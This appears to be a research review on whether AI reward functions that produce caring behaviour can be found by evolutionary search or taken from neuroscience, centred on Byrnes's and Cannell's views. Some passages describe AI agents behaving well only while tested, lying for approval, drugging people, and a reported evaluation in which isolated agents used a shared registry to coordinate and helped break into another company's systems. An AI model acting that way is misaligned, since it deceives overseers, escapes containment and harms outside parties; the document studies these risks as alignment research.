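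The results support an innate tendency to pay attention to others more than an innate drive to imitate them, since attention and ordinary reward were enough to produce faithful copying. Whether even this tendency is necessary probably depends on the learner. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that a simple enough world or a powerful enough algorithm could make the attention loss unnecessary. An outer loop could test this by setting the weight of a reward for watching others, using curious agents in a world that also contains other endlessly complicated things to watch. If Cannell is right, the weight should shrink towards zero as the learners improve.

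## Comparing discovered rewards with human social drives

Researchers often use words for human feelings, such as fear, guilt, envy and anxiety, to describe the rewards in these experiments. The words suggest a likeness but leave open how close it is. A reward can match a human drive in three grades, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. Behaviour: the agent usually does what a person with the drive would do.
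2. Circumstances: the agent's behaviour also changes when the person's would, for example when a friend turns into an enemy.
3. Mechanism: the agent's reward comes from the same kind of information, processed in the same way.

The reward that Wang and colleagues evolved for Cleanup matches a human drive only in behaviour. It is roughly the sum of all the players' recent gains, so an agent with this reward leaves the apples to clean the river, much as a public-spirited villager might clear a ditch that waters everyone's crops. If one neighbour had been stealing from the rest, many villagers would want the thief to have less, but the agent would value the thief's apples as much as before because its reward doesn't depend on how anyone got them. The agent also receives the players' gains as a list of numbers, whereas the villager has to judge how others are doing from faces, conversation and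 memory.

### Sympathy, approval and related drives

Byrnes describes human social drives as parts of a reward function, which makes them easier to compare with the results of a search. His *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of reward. Which one you get depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

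| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes adds that the reaction is stronger when the interaction feels more important. In rough form:

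social reward = friend or enemy × importance × how happy the other person seems

Suppose a friend counts as +1 and an enemy as −1, and happiness runs from −1 to 1. Your boss has an importance of 0.9 and your neighbour 0.3. If both are friends and seem delighted (a happiness of 1), your boss's delight gives you a reward of 0.9 and your neighbour's gives you 0.3. If your neighbour becomes an enemy, the same delight gives you a reward of −0.3.

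In this account, the same circuit produces approval reward. It reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at such moments the other person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to feel good about you in particular.

The change of sign could explain revenge, because an enemy's suffering becomes rewarding. Byrnes suggests that we come to see people as friends if good things happen when they are around, and perhaps as enemies if bad things do. The idea about friends fits an experiment described by USC Dornsife, in which people began to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and still cared after the rewards stopped.

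Anger at unfairness towards a third person is harder to explain. It could come from sympathy for the victim or from a wish for approval. In one of Byrnes's examples, mocking a stranger's unfashionable jeans feels good because you imagine your friends agreeing with you. But a wish for approval seems to explain why people keep punishing unfairness better than why they started, since you can't expect credit for punishing someone until other people already see it as a sign of good values.

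Pride, on this view, is approval reward that people give themselves by imagining how they look to those they admire. Guilt seems to work similarly. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes observes that he feels guiltiest at the moment he imagines a friend's disappointment. Shame may have the same source. Byrnes attributes love, loneliness and the wish for company to other circuits, which he has worked out less fully.

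Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, argues that feeling concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld thought instead that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain, and one might similarly object that people who help because it is rewarding are only helping themselves. Byrnes's account is compatible with Batson's because it separates reward, a signal in the brain, from desire, a learned idea that has come to seem good in itself. Through sympathy reward, someone can learn to want a friend's recovery, just as a monkey learns from sweetness to want fruit and not a brain signal.

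The account is still a hypothesis. Byrnes calls his explanations of particular instincts speculative, and he doesn't know which neurons would carry the friend-or-enemy signal.

### The nearest results of a search

The table sets each human drive beside the most similar thing that a search has found:

| Human drive | Nearest result | Grade of match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Wang and colleagues' reward for other players' gains | Behaviour | Friends, enemies and any judgement of how others feel |
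| Approval | The incentives that Yang and colleagues' agents learn to give one another | Behaviour, in part | Any wish for approval apart from the payment |
| Anger at unfairness and revenge | The refusal of low offers in Patra and colleagues' simulation | Behaviour | A reward, since the search selected strategies |
| Attachment | The prey's reward for seeing other prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation | Behaviour | A bond with a particular companion |
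| Care for the young | The feeding of infants in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' simulation | Behaviour | A reward, since the search selected the networks that choose actions |
| Pride and shame | None | None | Any sense of how one looks to others |

Of the human social drives, attachment comes closest to matching the circumstances in which the prey's reward evolved, because prey evolved a stronger reward for being near each other where predators hunted better. But this difference arose between populations, over hundreds of generations. Within a prey animal's life, a predator's approach doesn't make company more rewarding, because the reward has separate terms for nearby prey and nearby predators. Human attachment also concerns particular people. A small child may be happy to see a familiar adult and frightened by a stranger, whereas the prey's reward is the same for any other prey at the same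 distance.

Hand-designed rewards resemble human social drives more closely than discovered ones in some respects. The inequity aversion used in Harvest responds to who is ahead and who is behind, as many people do, but economists devised its formula to describe people.

### Evolved signals that resemble emotional appraisal

Two studies directly compared the results of a search with human psychology, although neither is mainly about social drives. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) started from appraisal theories, which hold that emotions arise when people evaluate their situation, for instance by how new or pleasant it is. They wanted to know whether evolution would arrive at similar evaluations if nobody built them in.

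They used genetic programming to evolve reward functions for agents that hunted prey in grid worlds and could not perceive everything they needed to know. The programs could combine facts such as how often the agent had visited a state, what value it attached to an action, and how far away a likely goal seemed. Fitness was the total amount of prey caught. From the fittest reward functions, the researchers extracted five signals:

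- Fitness: how much task reward the agent expects from an action.
- Value: how much reward it expects in the long run.
- Advantage: how good an action is compared with the best one available.
- Predictability: how likely the action was to lead to the state that followed.
- Novelty: how unfamiliar a state is.

The researchers then searched over weighted sums of the five signals in larger, more complex worlds modelled on Pac-Man. These sums guided agents better than the task reward alone, so the signals were useful outside the worlds in which they had evolved.

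Finally, Sequeira and colleagues compared the signals with five dimensions from appraisal theory: novelty, pleasantness, motivation, ability to cope, and social considerations. They found that the signals could be related to how people evaluate their surroundings. Novelty is the most obvious match. Appraisal theories describe what emotions depend on, so this finding concerns the circumstances that give rise to emotions as well as behaviour.

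The evidence for this likeness is fairly weak, however, because the researchers judged it themselves and compared the signals with a theory instead of with people's reactions. Visit counts and estimated values are also standard parts of learning algorithms, so a search that can combine them is quite likely to find something like novelty or pleasantness. Even so, the result is more informative than their earlier work. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built reward features by hand from four appraisal dimensions, which could show that such features help a learner but not that a search would find them.

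None of the five evolved signals concerns other agents. In *Emerging Social Awareness*, Sequeira, Melo and colleagues had studied agents that shared resources, but they themselves included in the reward whether an agent was being considerate to others.

### Habituation and comparison

Dubey and colleagues worked in the other direction. They chose reward terms that resemble two features of human happiness and then searched for the weights that would help a learner most. The reward was:

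reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is its aspiration level. The second term shrinks as the agent gets used to high rewards.

The agents were Q-learners on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, where food gave a task reward of 1 and poison gave −1. The researchers searched over the weights and the aspiration level in three versions of this world. These are the average totals of task reward for the best agents of each type:

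| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| The agent moves to a random square after each visit (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

In the third world, an agent with both expectation and comparison did slightly better still, with 2,846. This gain of about 7% is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of more than 500).

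Comparison helped mainly by making agents explore. The best comparison agent in the first world had a w₃ of 0.4 and an aspiration level of 0.9. It therefore received 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04 at the food and 0.4 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.36 on an empty square. The penalty on empty squares drove the agent towards squares it hadn't tried, as the small penalties for hunger did in the boxes experiment. An agent that received only the task reward but started with optimistic estimates might have explored just as well.

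Expectation helped when the food moved. An agent with only the task reward valued the old location so highly that it kept returning there for a long time. Habituation kept that value lower, so the agent stopped returning sooner. This is a plausible reason for an animal to get used to good fortune. People also get used to good fortune, and they do so in roughly similar circumstances.

The match with human comparison is weaker. People often compare themselves with their peers, but these simulations had no other agents, and the researchers set the aspiration level. The best level also depended heavily on the environment, at 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food and 0.05 when it had to find its way back each time. Dubey and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn its level from its peers or inherit it from its culture or parents. Researchers could test this with an outer loop that lets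 the level depend on other agents' rewards, which would make the agent's dissatisfaction closer to envy.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

The human reward function may also differ from nearly all artificial ones in a more basic way. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that human social rewards also depend on the person's own thoughts. For example, if you realise that a confusing remark someone important made an hour ago was a compliment, the realisation is rewarding, although nothing outside your head has changed.

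Byrnes explains the benefit with a fear of spiders. Genes can specify a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for one you only suspect is nearby. If only visible spiders triggered a negative reward, you would learn to avoid it by closing your eyes. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could do much the same by turning away from a predator. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its innate reaction to spiders, and that this prediction can set off the reaction. The thought of a hidden spider shares a lot with the sight of one, so it triggers a real negative reward, and you keep avoiding hidden spiders.

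A friend's suffering can be painful even when the friend is far away, and approval can be rewarding even when you only imagine it. The imagined version is weaker but always available. Byrnes thinks many people turn their attention to how they look to others thousands of times a day without noticing.

A reward of this kind also gives people a reason to control their thoughts. Someone who feels bad about another person's suffering can help, but can also look away or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, an enemy or less than human. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always avoid the feeling in these ways. He suggests that approval reward is part of the answer, because people like to imagine that others see them as compassionate.

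Searches have found some rewards that depend on the agent's internal state. The bird's reward for neglected actions depends on its memory, and the penalty in the dark room depends on errors in the agent's model. Byrnes likewise lists curiosity as an exception among artificial rewards. But no search seems to have produced a social reward that responds to the agent's thoughts about others. The social rewards found so far depend on quantities the simulation already measures, such as the distance to the nearest prey or another player's score.

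### How a genome could refer to "my friend is hurt"

For the genes to make a thought rewarding or painful, there must be some way for them to pick it out. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines an acquaintance making a political comment that implies she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of the comment consists of activity in neurons that acquired their meaning during his life. The genes can't simply connect those neurons to a circuit for wounded pride, because nothing in the genome could identify them in advance.

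Artificial neural networks have the same problem. Suppose unit 412 in one agent's network comes to respond to the idea "my friend is hurt". The agent's offspring starts with different random weights, so its unit 412 may come to respond to rivers. If the offspring inherited a negative reward for activity in unit 412, it would learn to avoid rivers. Further learning during life wouldn't solve this by itself, because the learning algorithm would need a signal that occurs when a friend really is hurt.

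Newly hatched geese show how a solution might work. They follow the first suitable object, normally their mother, that they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector for mother-like objects trains a more precise recogniser during these hours, after which the training stops. The genes can connect the recogniser's output to a reward for staying close without specifying what the mother looks like, because they specify where that output goes. The innate detector is not very selective, and geese have imprinted on boots and boxes.

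Byrnes's proposal for "my friend is hurt" is more complicated:

1. A predictor in the brain learns which of a person's thoughts go with their own pleasure or pain.
2. Innate detectors respond to cues such as a face or a voice. Another predictor extends this response to thoughts of people who are absent.
3. When the brain registers another person in this way, attention shifts away from the body's own sensations for a fraction of a second.
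4. If the first predictor signals pain during that moment, the pain probably belongs to the other person.
5. An innate circuit combines this signal with the friend-or-enemy setting and issues a reward or a punishment.

The circuit can respond only to what another person seems to feel, not directly to what they see or think, because the innate parts of the brain have signals for pain and excitement but no way to represent something like a saxophone.

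The closest artificial counterpart comes from Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents estimated others' rewards with a predictor trained on their own rewards. The mechanism partly matches, but the researchers programmed in whose situation the predictor should evaluate.

Evolutionary searches have avoided the grounding problem in similar ways. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a list of all the players' rewards with its own always first, so an evolved weight meant the same thing in every agent. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the reward function had separate inputs for prey and predators. A reward network that takes in the whole screen, like the one Zheng and colleagues used for Atari games, has to learn what to recognise. New agents could inherit a network that already recognised a hurt friend only if a hurt friend looked much the same in every lifetime. The network wouldn't help with a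 friend whose face the agent had to learn, or with an injury described in words.

Some researchers doubt that the brain needs a special solution. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Against empathy-by-default*, Beren Millidge argues that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it follows naturally from how brains learn about reward. A brain that has learned to dislike its own pain would also react to similar situations involving others. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta, and that a learned desire fades if it fails to predict reward. The selfish agents in Hughes and colleagues' Dictate apples game never learned to share, which slightly supports Byrnes. But their networks may not have represented the other agent's situation well enough for a fair test.

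The problem would also be easier if the cortex had much innate structure, as Pinker holds. The genes could then connect a drive to a concept whose location in the brain they had already specified.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

In a simulation, we can inspect the reward function, but with people we usually have to infer it from what they do. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a chef always cooks when working with a colleague who loves to see dishes go out. The chef may enjoy cooking or want the colleague to be happy. To find out which, we could pair the chef with someone who doesn't care about the dishes. A chef who enjoys cooking will continue, but one who only wanted to please the colleague will probably stop.

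Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a method. They assume that each agent i in a group of n has the reward:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ

The sum runs over the other agents in the group. The agent's own reward is rᵢ, and λᵢ is its altruism. An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish, one with a λ of 1 weights the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ is rewarded more when the others do badly.

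If we observe only one group of n agents, we can't fully recover their own interests, even if we know every λ. For example, potential-based additions can change the reward without changing the behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that adding one agent and regrouping removes most of this ambiguity. If each of the n + 1 agents appears in two groups that affect its situation differently enough, only one value of each λ is possible, and we can recover the agents' own interests up to a constant. The second group helps because an error in λ has a different effect in each group, so the same wrong guess about an agent's own interests can't offset it in both.

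The tests used random games with three players and 512 states, and behaviour from four agents in different combinations. On a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1, the best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024. With the same amount of data from a single group, its error was 0.352. A second method depended less on regrouping, with an error of 0.040 when the agents were regrouped and 0.059 when they were not.

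In a simulated kitchen, three chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver dishes, and one wanted to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. When the method used data from all three pairs instead of one, its error in inferring the chefs' own interests fell from 0.225 to 0.016. The researchers then used the inferred interests to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. With data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly as if it had been given the chefs' true interests. A partner based on an older method did not help the chef more as its intended altruism rose, and sometimes helped less, because that method had inferred the chef's interests incorrectly.

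These experiments used simulated agents that fitted the model, but people may not fit it. The method assumes that agents already know one another's interests and are equally altruistic towards everyone. If Byrnes is right about friends and enemies, changing someone's companions also changes how altruistic they are. For example, a chef who stops cooking for a new colleague may just dislike that colleague.

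The model also has no term for approval. A chef who wants a colleague's gratitude may act exactly like one who wants the colleague to be happy, whoever the colleague is. To tell these motives apart, we would need to give the chef a chance to help in secret. Similarly, an outer loop selects rewards only through the behaviour they produce, so it can't favour sympathy over a wish for approval unless the two sometimes lead agents to act differently in ways that affect fitness.

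## Finding social instincts by search or from neuroscience

Someone who wanted to build an AGI that cares about people would therefore need more than evidence that it acts kindly. Byrnes imagines a brain-like AGI, which learns much as a human brain does. Its programmers can write any reward function into its code. They could use an outer loop to search for one in a simulated world, or they could work out the human reward function from the brain, remove the parts they don't want, and code the rest. Byrnes favours working from the brain. He has argued about this at length with Jacob Cannell, who thinks human social motives have simpler origins and expects more from simulations.

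### The case for a search

The argument for letting a search find the drives has three premises:

1. Natural selection once produced a reward function that leads people to care about one another, at least some of the time, and the process required no understanding of brains.
2. Programmers can specify fitness even where they can't specify a drive. They can count how many infants survive in a simulated band without knowing what makes a parent devoted.
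3. They can test the results before using them.

If all three hold, programmers could obtain a caring reward function without first explaining how human care works.

The first premise shows that such a reward function exists, but not that another search would probably find one. Evolution has produced many social animals, but few would be safe to put in charge of people. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families from birth, and that someone often ends up badly injured.

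The second premise has better support. Kanagawa and Doya did not build in a reward for company, but most of their simulated prey populations evolved one. However, a search finds whatever raises fitness, and in that simulation an attraction to company was enough to raise it.

The search therefore depends heavily on the tests. If programmers could reliably recognise a good result, a search could be worth running even if it failed 999 times out of 1,000. Tests are least reliable for an agent that will later become more capable, because a drive that suits a weak learner may do harm in a strong one.

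### The wrong niche

Byrnes objects that a search selects whatever drives raise fitness in the environment it uses. He thinks human social drives fit life in small, highly social bands of hunter-gatherers too well for this to be a coincidence. If agents' fitness depended on designing better solar cells, a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness would not help them.

Programmers could simulate bands of foragers instead, but they would have to know which features of those bands mattered. In one of the models that Alger and Weibull review, selection favours concern for a partner if the two agents' efforts reinforce each other, and spite if their efforts interfere with each other. Two simulated bands could look equally realistic and differ only in whether their members' efforts reinforce each other or interfere.

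Cannell replied that the niche matters less than Byrnes thinks because few social motives are innate. In his view, people start with curiosity, a drive for empowerment, some emotional circuits such as anger, and some capacity for empathy, and they learn the rest. He explains revenge as planning while angry, and guilt as regret combined with empathy. He also thinks the wish for status needs no drive of its own. Infants learn to control whatever affects them, first their limbs and later, through the same learning signal, what their parents believe.

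Byrnes answered that people seek revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, not because they once worked out that it was useful, and that they sometimes act on this desire even when it ruins everything else they want. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he adds that a reputation for vengefulness may well protect someone, but that most vengeful people have never thought about why it would. He notes that people differ enormously in the strength of their social drives, and that people with weak ones can still be clever and effective. This is some evidence that the drives don't simply follow from being a good general learner, although Cannell could attribute much of the variation to differences in empathy.

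Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they seem to. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell called this reasonable. Byrnes is open to the idea that two or three circuits account for most human social behaviour and that hundreds of others add only details, though he leans against it. He suspects that reactions such as disgust and the response to eye contact have their own circuits. He has also moved somewhat towards Cannell's view of status. He once insisted that the drive for status is innate, but he now thinks that status is too abstract for genes to specify and that people pursue it as a result of approval reward.

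Even if Cannell is right about revenge and status, a search would still have to find empathy. He accepts that empathy is partly innate, that a capable agent could do without it, and that it is probably more fragile than curiosity because it depends on what the agent has learned about other minds. A short list of innate drives would make the search easier, but the length of the list matters less for safety than whether the search finds empathy.

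### The wrong target

A search might produce real concern for others and still fail, because the others in the simulation are not human. Byrnes expects evolved agents to direct their social instincts at the agents they evolved with. If such an agent met people, it might treat them as members of its group, as outsiders, or as things its social instincts don't apply to. He thinks it is impossible to predict which.

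Kanagawa and Doya's prey illustrate the difficulty. The evolved weights don't determine whether a human, who is neither prey nor predator, should trigger an animal's sensor for other prey or its sensor for predators. If the human triggered the prey sensor, the animal would usually want to stay close, but if the human triggered the predator sensor, it would usually want to get away.

Cannell found this objection strange. He argued that an agent would need a very specific detector to tell simulated humans from real ones, and would have to be confident that the world outside its simulation was not another simulation. He expected programmers to raise agents among realistic simulated people, using technology descended from video games. He said it would be odd if such agents failed to recognise real people as thinking beings, given how readily humans see minds in animals and even in objects.

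This answers the question of recognition well, but recognising that someone has feelings is different from caring about them. Byrnes gives the example of factory farming. The people who run factory farms can see that the animals are alive and aware, yet their social instincts don't lead them to protect the animals. People's instincts also differ in borderline cases, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies.

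Cannell's reply also depends on how the humans are simulated. If they are evolving agents too, the agents learn to deal with others as quick and powerful as themselves, but real people would be much slower and weaker than an advanced AGI, and less useful as allies. If they are scripted characters, the designers can make them as slow and weak as they like, but must also script how people respond to kindness and betrayal, which is much of what the search was supposed to discover.

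Byrnes's third worry, that nobody can predict the outcome, has some experimental support. In Kanagawa and Doya's experiments, prey came to fear predators under some random seeds and to like the sight of them under others. Unpredictability would matter less if programmers could keep the good outcomes and discard the rest, which is roughly what Cannell proposes.

### Raising agents in closed simulations

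*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes having brain-like agents grow up and live together in a closed simulation, or simbox. LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment". An agent should learn what others want and help them get it or, where it can't tell what they want, help them keep their options open. Designers would build in an empathy mechanism modelled on the brain's, observe how the agents treat one another as they gain power, and then improve the most altruistic designs.

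An agent that knows it is being tested could behave well until its release. Cannell proposes controlling what the agents know by raising them in something like a premodern or fantasy world, with no computers and nothing from which they could infer that they were in a simulation.

The plan avoids much of the niche objection because designers select for altruism directly instead of hoping that it helps agents survive. The search is therefore guided, and its main mechanism already comes from neuroscience. The plan also lets the programmers observe rare situations many times. For example, they could make one agent a king in a thousand different kingdoms and watch how it used its power.

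A recent incident is strong evidence against relying on isolation alone to contain AI agents, but weaker evidence against isolating agents that have never heard of software, as Cannell proposes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated computing environment. The agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them later helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These agents knew a great deal about computers, which is the knowledge Cannell would withhold.

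However, an agent kept ignorant of the modern world, such as one raised in a medieval village, can't do the work people want from an AGI, so someone has to teach it afterwards. Its reward function can stay the same, but learning will give it new options and may change its desires. For example, if an agent ruled as king and never drugged its subjects into contentment, it may just not have known how. To tell sympathy from a wish for approval, the designers would also have to make some agents believe that nobody would ever find out what they did.

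### How much of the human circuitry is known

The alternative is to start from human social instincts, a reward function that has already produced compassion towards humans. We know a great deal about how people with these instincts behave, but we lack a description of the instincts precise enough to program.

Researchers know most about the simple detectors. Some evidence suggests that the superior colliculus, a small structure in the brainstem, has an innate detector for human faces. Byrnes explains that it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A similar circuit in mice warns them of birds by responding to any dark blob that expands in the upper part of their view. These findings support the idea that innate circuits use crude cues and that detailed recognition is learned. Cannell agrees, and calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching". But a face detector doesn't explain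 why it is painful to see a friend cry.

There is only a hypothesis for that step. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls Byrnes's two-part account of the brain a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but nobody seems to have traced a human social drive through the circuit he proposes. The proposal is also still changing. Byrnes recently revised it after thinking further about the orienting reflex, which turns an animal's attention towards something new. He now refers to a "social attention reflex" where he used to refer to a flag for "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

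Byrnes suggests that a detailed map of the cells and connections in part of the hypothalamus could provide a useful hint, but no such map exists for the whole human hypothalamus and brainstem. A wiring diagram wouldn't be enough by itself, because cells in the hypothalamus also communicate through peptides that spread beyond their direct connections, and a diagram wouldn't show what someone was thinking when a cell fired. Byrnes also complains that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward but almost none on what its reward function is.

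He doesn't expect a complete answer, but hopes more realistically to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. However, the missing part may be what restrains the rest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers an AGI with sympathy reward alone. It would want people to feel pleasure and not pain, and if it were powerful enough, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In humans, approval reward normally opposes this, because people take pride in respecting what others want. A team that recovered only the circuit for sympathy would have built something very dangerous, even though it might think it had captured most of human kindness.

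A perfect copy of human drives would not guarantee success either, because those drives develop in a human body, at human speed, among people who can respond. Byrnes describes an easy argument for safety and a hard one. The easy argument is that whatever we observe in people will also be true of the AGI because it lies within the human range in every respect, but that premise will almost certainly be false. The hard argument requires a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and nobody has written one.

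### Leaving out the worst drives

If the human reward function became known, few people would want to copy all of it. Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude reward, provocation reward, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. He thinks compassion and schadenfreude are separable enough for designers to reduce schadenfreude to zero and raise compassion, perhaps beyond the human range.

This edit would be simple in code, though at first it seems to conflict with his own theory, in which one circuit produces both and only the sign differs between friends and enemies. A programmer could replace every negative value of the friend-or-enemy factor with zero, so that an enemy's delight would have zero value.

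This removes the pleasure in an enemy's pain without creating any concern for the enemy. An AGI that came to see a group of people as enemies would be indifferent to them, which could be almost as bad. If the programmer instead set the factor to +1 for everyone, the AGI would sympathise with a torturer as much as with the victim. It might also be easy to exploit, since the desire to retaliate helps protect people from bullies. Byrnes expects such side effects and thinks there may be ways around them.

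Approval reward is harder to edit. Byrnes thinks it produces honesty, pride in one's principles and respect for norms, but also status-seeking and the wish to take credit and avoid blame. On his account these all come from the same mechanism, so a designer can't remove only the bad ones by switching off a circuit. An AGI that wants a particular person's approval may learn to lie to get it.

Byrnes therefore looks for an indirect way to get the good half. He thinks some people start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. They come to admire others who share it, and approval reward then makes them proud to be that kind of person themselves. If an AGI went through the same steps, it might take pride in being truthful even when a lie would please its listeners. Byrnes calls this route "desire-first", as opposed to "person-first", where the agent adopts whatever the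 people it admires approve of. He knows the idea sounds odd, and he writes a dialogue in which a pessimist calls it a Rube Goldberg plan and asks an optimist why it should survive in a world utterly unlike the one in which it works for humans. He also admits that he modelled the idea partly on his own temperament.

To install any of these drives, programmers would have to find and label the AGI's concepts for human emotions, make sure it uses those concepts when it thinks about people, and connect the resulting thoughts to reward. Byrnes leans towards finding the concepts by inspecting the AGI's network after it has watched many videos of people. All the methods he considers for this step would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which doesn't exist. Watching videos could support sympathy but not approval, because people in a video don't react to the viewer.

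Programmers would have an advantage over evolution because they could use ordinary machine learning to train accurate detectors for human faces and speech, whereas the brain's innate face detection relies on a pattern of three dark blobs. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, because he thinks an AGI that cared about people would treat animals well if people wanted it to. Accurate detectors would reduce the risk that an AGI would care as little about humans as most people care about bacteria, or that it would spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

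### Cost and readability

Repeating all of animal evolution would take an impractical amount of computing. Searching for a reward function takes far less, because the learning algorithm already exists, but it still requires raising many agents. If an agent needs 10 years of experience to grow up, each candidate reward function needs a band of 20 agents, and the search tries 1,000 candidates, the total is 200,000 years of experience. With each machine simulating one agent at 100 times human speed, the search would take 1,000 machines two years.

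A thousand candidates is also very few when the reward function might take thousands of lines to write. Kanagawa and Doya's agents were far simpler, with only four evolved numbers each, and still needed long runs.

Byrnes's own assumptions weaken this objection. In the scenario he plans for, brain-like AGI needs much less computing than most people expect, and programmers can train a new one from scratch quickly and often. The computing required would then do little to rule out a search, so his case against one has to rest on the niche, the target and the unpredictable outcome.

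The neuroscience approach produces more readable reward functions. People write the rules for stated reasons, which others can check. A search over four weights also gives a readable result, but a search flexible enough to discover something like guilt would probably produce a large neural network or convoluted code. Its designers could observe what the agents did without knowing why. But even a perfectly readable reward function doesn't show which desires an agent will learn, so programmers would need to inspect those desires directly, however they obtained the reward function.

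### Letting a search set the strengths

The two routes can also be combined by taking the form of the reward function from neuroscience and using a search to set the strength of each part. Dubey and colleagues did this on a small scale, taking habituation and comparison from psychology and searching for the best weights.

Such a search could set the strength of the sympathy reward. Byrnes writes in his notes that an extremely strong sympathy reward would overwhelm everything else and make the AGI force happiness on people, while an extremely weak one would have no effect. The optimist in his notes concludes that there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without taking over. The pessimist replies that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

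The pessimist is right about the logic, as an invented example shows. An AGI that is rewarded for interesting work and for people's happiness has three options, and k is the strength of its sympathy:

| Option | Reward for the work | People's happiness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore people | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Help them | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10k |
| Drug them | 4 | 100 | 4 + 100k |

The AGI prefers helping people to ignoring them only if k is above 0.2, but it prefers helping to drugging only if k is below about 0.07, so no strength of sympathy makes helping the best option. If the AGI also has something like approval reward, and lost pride subtracts 50 from its reward when it drugs people against their will, helping is the best option whenever k is between 0.2 and about 0.62. The search can find a good strength only if the form of the reward function allows one.

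The search must also include the dangerous option. If the simulated agents hadn't discovered how to drug anyone, every k above 0.2 would score equally well, including values that lead to disaster later.

Someone also has to decide what the search should maximise. Maximising survival would bring back the problem of the niche. A better target would be a score for how well people fare under many different conditions, especially if these included cases where the agent has great power over them. Judging how an agent treats people is probably easier than writing a reward function that makes it treat them well, so the second premise of the case for search still applies. With two strengths to set and 20 values for each, the search would have only 400 combinations to try, which is more practical than evolving thousands of lines.

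A search could also check the neuroscience. If agents with Byrnes's proposed circuit grew up together and developed something like guilt, grudges and pride without further help, that would be evidence that the circuit is enough to produce these motives, though it would not show that human brains contain the circuit.

### When users do the selecting

Selection continues after the agents are released, whether their reward function came from search or from neuroscience. Byrnes expects competition to pressure companies to replace generous AGIs with ruthless ones. But customers also influence which agents survive. Brennan and colleagues model selection in which human users decide which agents get copied.

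In each generation, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Users reward one of the two, and only the copies that chose it are copied again. Suppose users reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A copy that always completes the task has the best chance of success, at 80%. But if every copy does so, the line dies out the first time users reward the rule. The line grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If users never reward breaking a rule, the fastest-growing line never breaks it.

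An agent can learn these proportions by counting what users have rewarded in each kind of situation, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialization. This avoids both the wrong niche and the wrong target, because selection takes place in human society and humans do the selecting. But it changes how agents act, not an inherited reward function. Users also reward what they notice and like, which may include flattery. The model assumes that users judge correctly, and it leaves out agents that manipulate them.

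What an agent learns from users can also wear off. Suppose it has learned to follow a rule and then enters training that rewards only completed tasks. The table gives the number of training episodes it takes to undo the lesson:

| Agent's memory | Earlier lessons from users | Until at least half of the copies break the rule | Until a single monitored copy has probably broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
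| Counts everything equally | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything equally | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades by 10% per episode | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With a hundred times as many lessons, a complete reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes less than ten times as long to appear.

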